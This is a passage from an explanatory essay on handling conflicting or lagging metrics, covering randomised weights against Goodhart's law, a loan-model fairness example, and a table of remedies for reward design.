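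Manheim also suggests randomising the weights or rewards. Whether this protects a lagging metric depends on how the reward works. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two metrics counts in the opening example. If the bonus rises with the score, options A and C still average 6 and B averages 5, so staff who do not mind risk will choose as they would under equal weights. If the bonus instead requires a score of at least 4 on the chosen metric, staff who choose B always get it, while those who choose A or C get it half the time.

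Employers can reduce the pressure on all metrics by using them as minimum standards, relying partly on human judgement, or not measuring some work at all. The last option is similar to the weak incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for. Manheim recommends imagining how people might cheat on a metric before introducing it, and reviewing it regularly afterwards.

### Keeping metrics that contradict each other

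*Embracing Contradiction* argues against merging conflicting metrics or dropping some of them. Its main example is fairness. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In one group 50 per cent would default, and in another 20 per cent. In both groups, the model catches 80 per cent of those who would default, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default. It therefore wrongly flags 20 per cent of the reliable applicants in the first group but only 5 per cent in the second. The bank cannot make all three rates equal across the groups unless the groups have the same default rate or the model makes no mistakes.

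The paper gives three reasons to keep all such metrics. People understand fairness differently, so dropping a metric removes somebody's view. Each metric also captures a part of the concept that the others miss. Finally, keeping them all protects against Goodhart's law, as mentioned earlier.

There is a stronger case for reporting each metric separately than for training on all of them. A bank that reports only one average cannot see which group is affected by its errors. The evidence for better training includes PCGrad's gains, but well-tuned weighted sums often matched them.

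Keeping every metric also doesn't tell the bank which model to use. The paper proposes accepting small inconsistencies. It cites research on 18 datasets in which many models nearly satisfied conflicting fairness criteria once researchers allowed small differences between groups. This tolerance is another threshold, so the bank still has to decide how large a difference to accept.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

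| Why the metric lags | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Its scores vary too little to influence training | Normalise each reward before adding them | Noise can count as much as real differences |
| The model can earn an easier reward while failing on this one | Give the easier reward only when the output also meets the harder goal | Weaker control over the easier metric |
| Its weight is lower than the designer's priorities call for | Raise the weight, or set a floor with a multiplier | Someone has to choose the weight or level |
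| The balanced outcome lies in a dent in the frontier | Use the geometric mean, the lowest score or a threshold for each case | The choice depends on the scales or the threshold |
| Nobody measures it | Add a rough metric, or weaken the incentives for competing work | More complexity, or less effort on measured work |
| People falsify or game it | Use independent checks, or hidden or random metrics | Higher costs, or less trust |
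| The work is badly organised | Change the working methods | Time and money for the change |
| It conflicts with another metric on the frontier | Add resources, or decide openly which metric matters more | Higher costs, or a loss on one metric |

A floor does harm if its metric cannot register improvement, because training will sacrifice the other metrics for a gain that can never appear.
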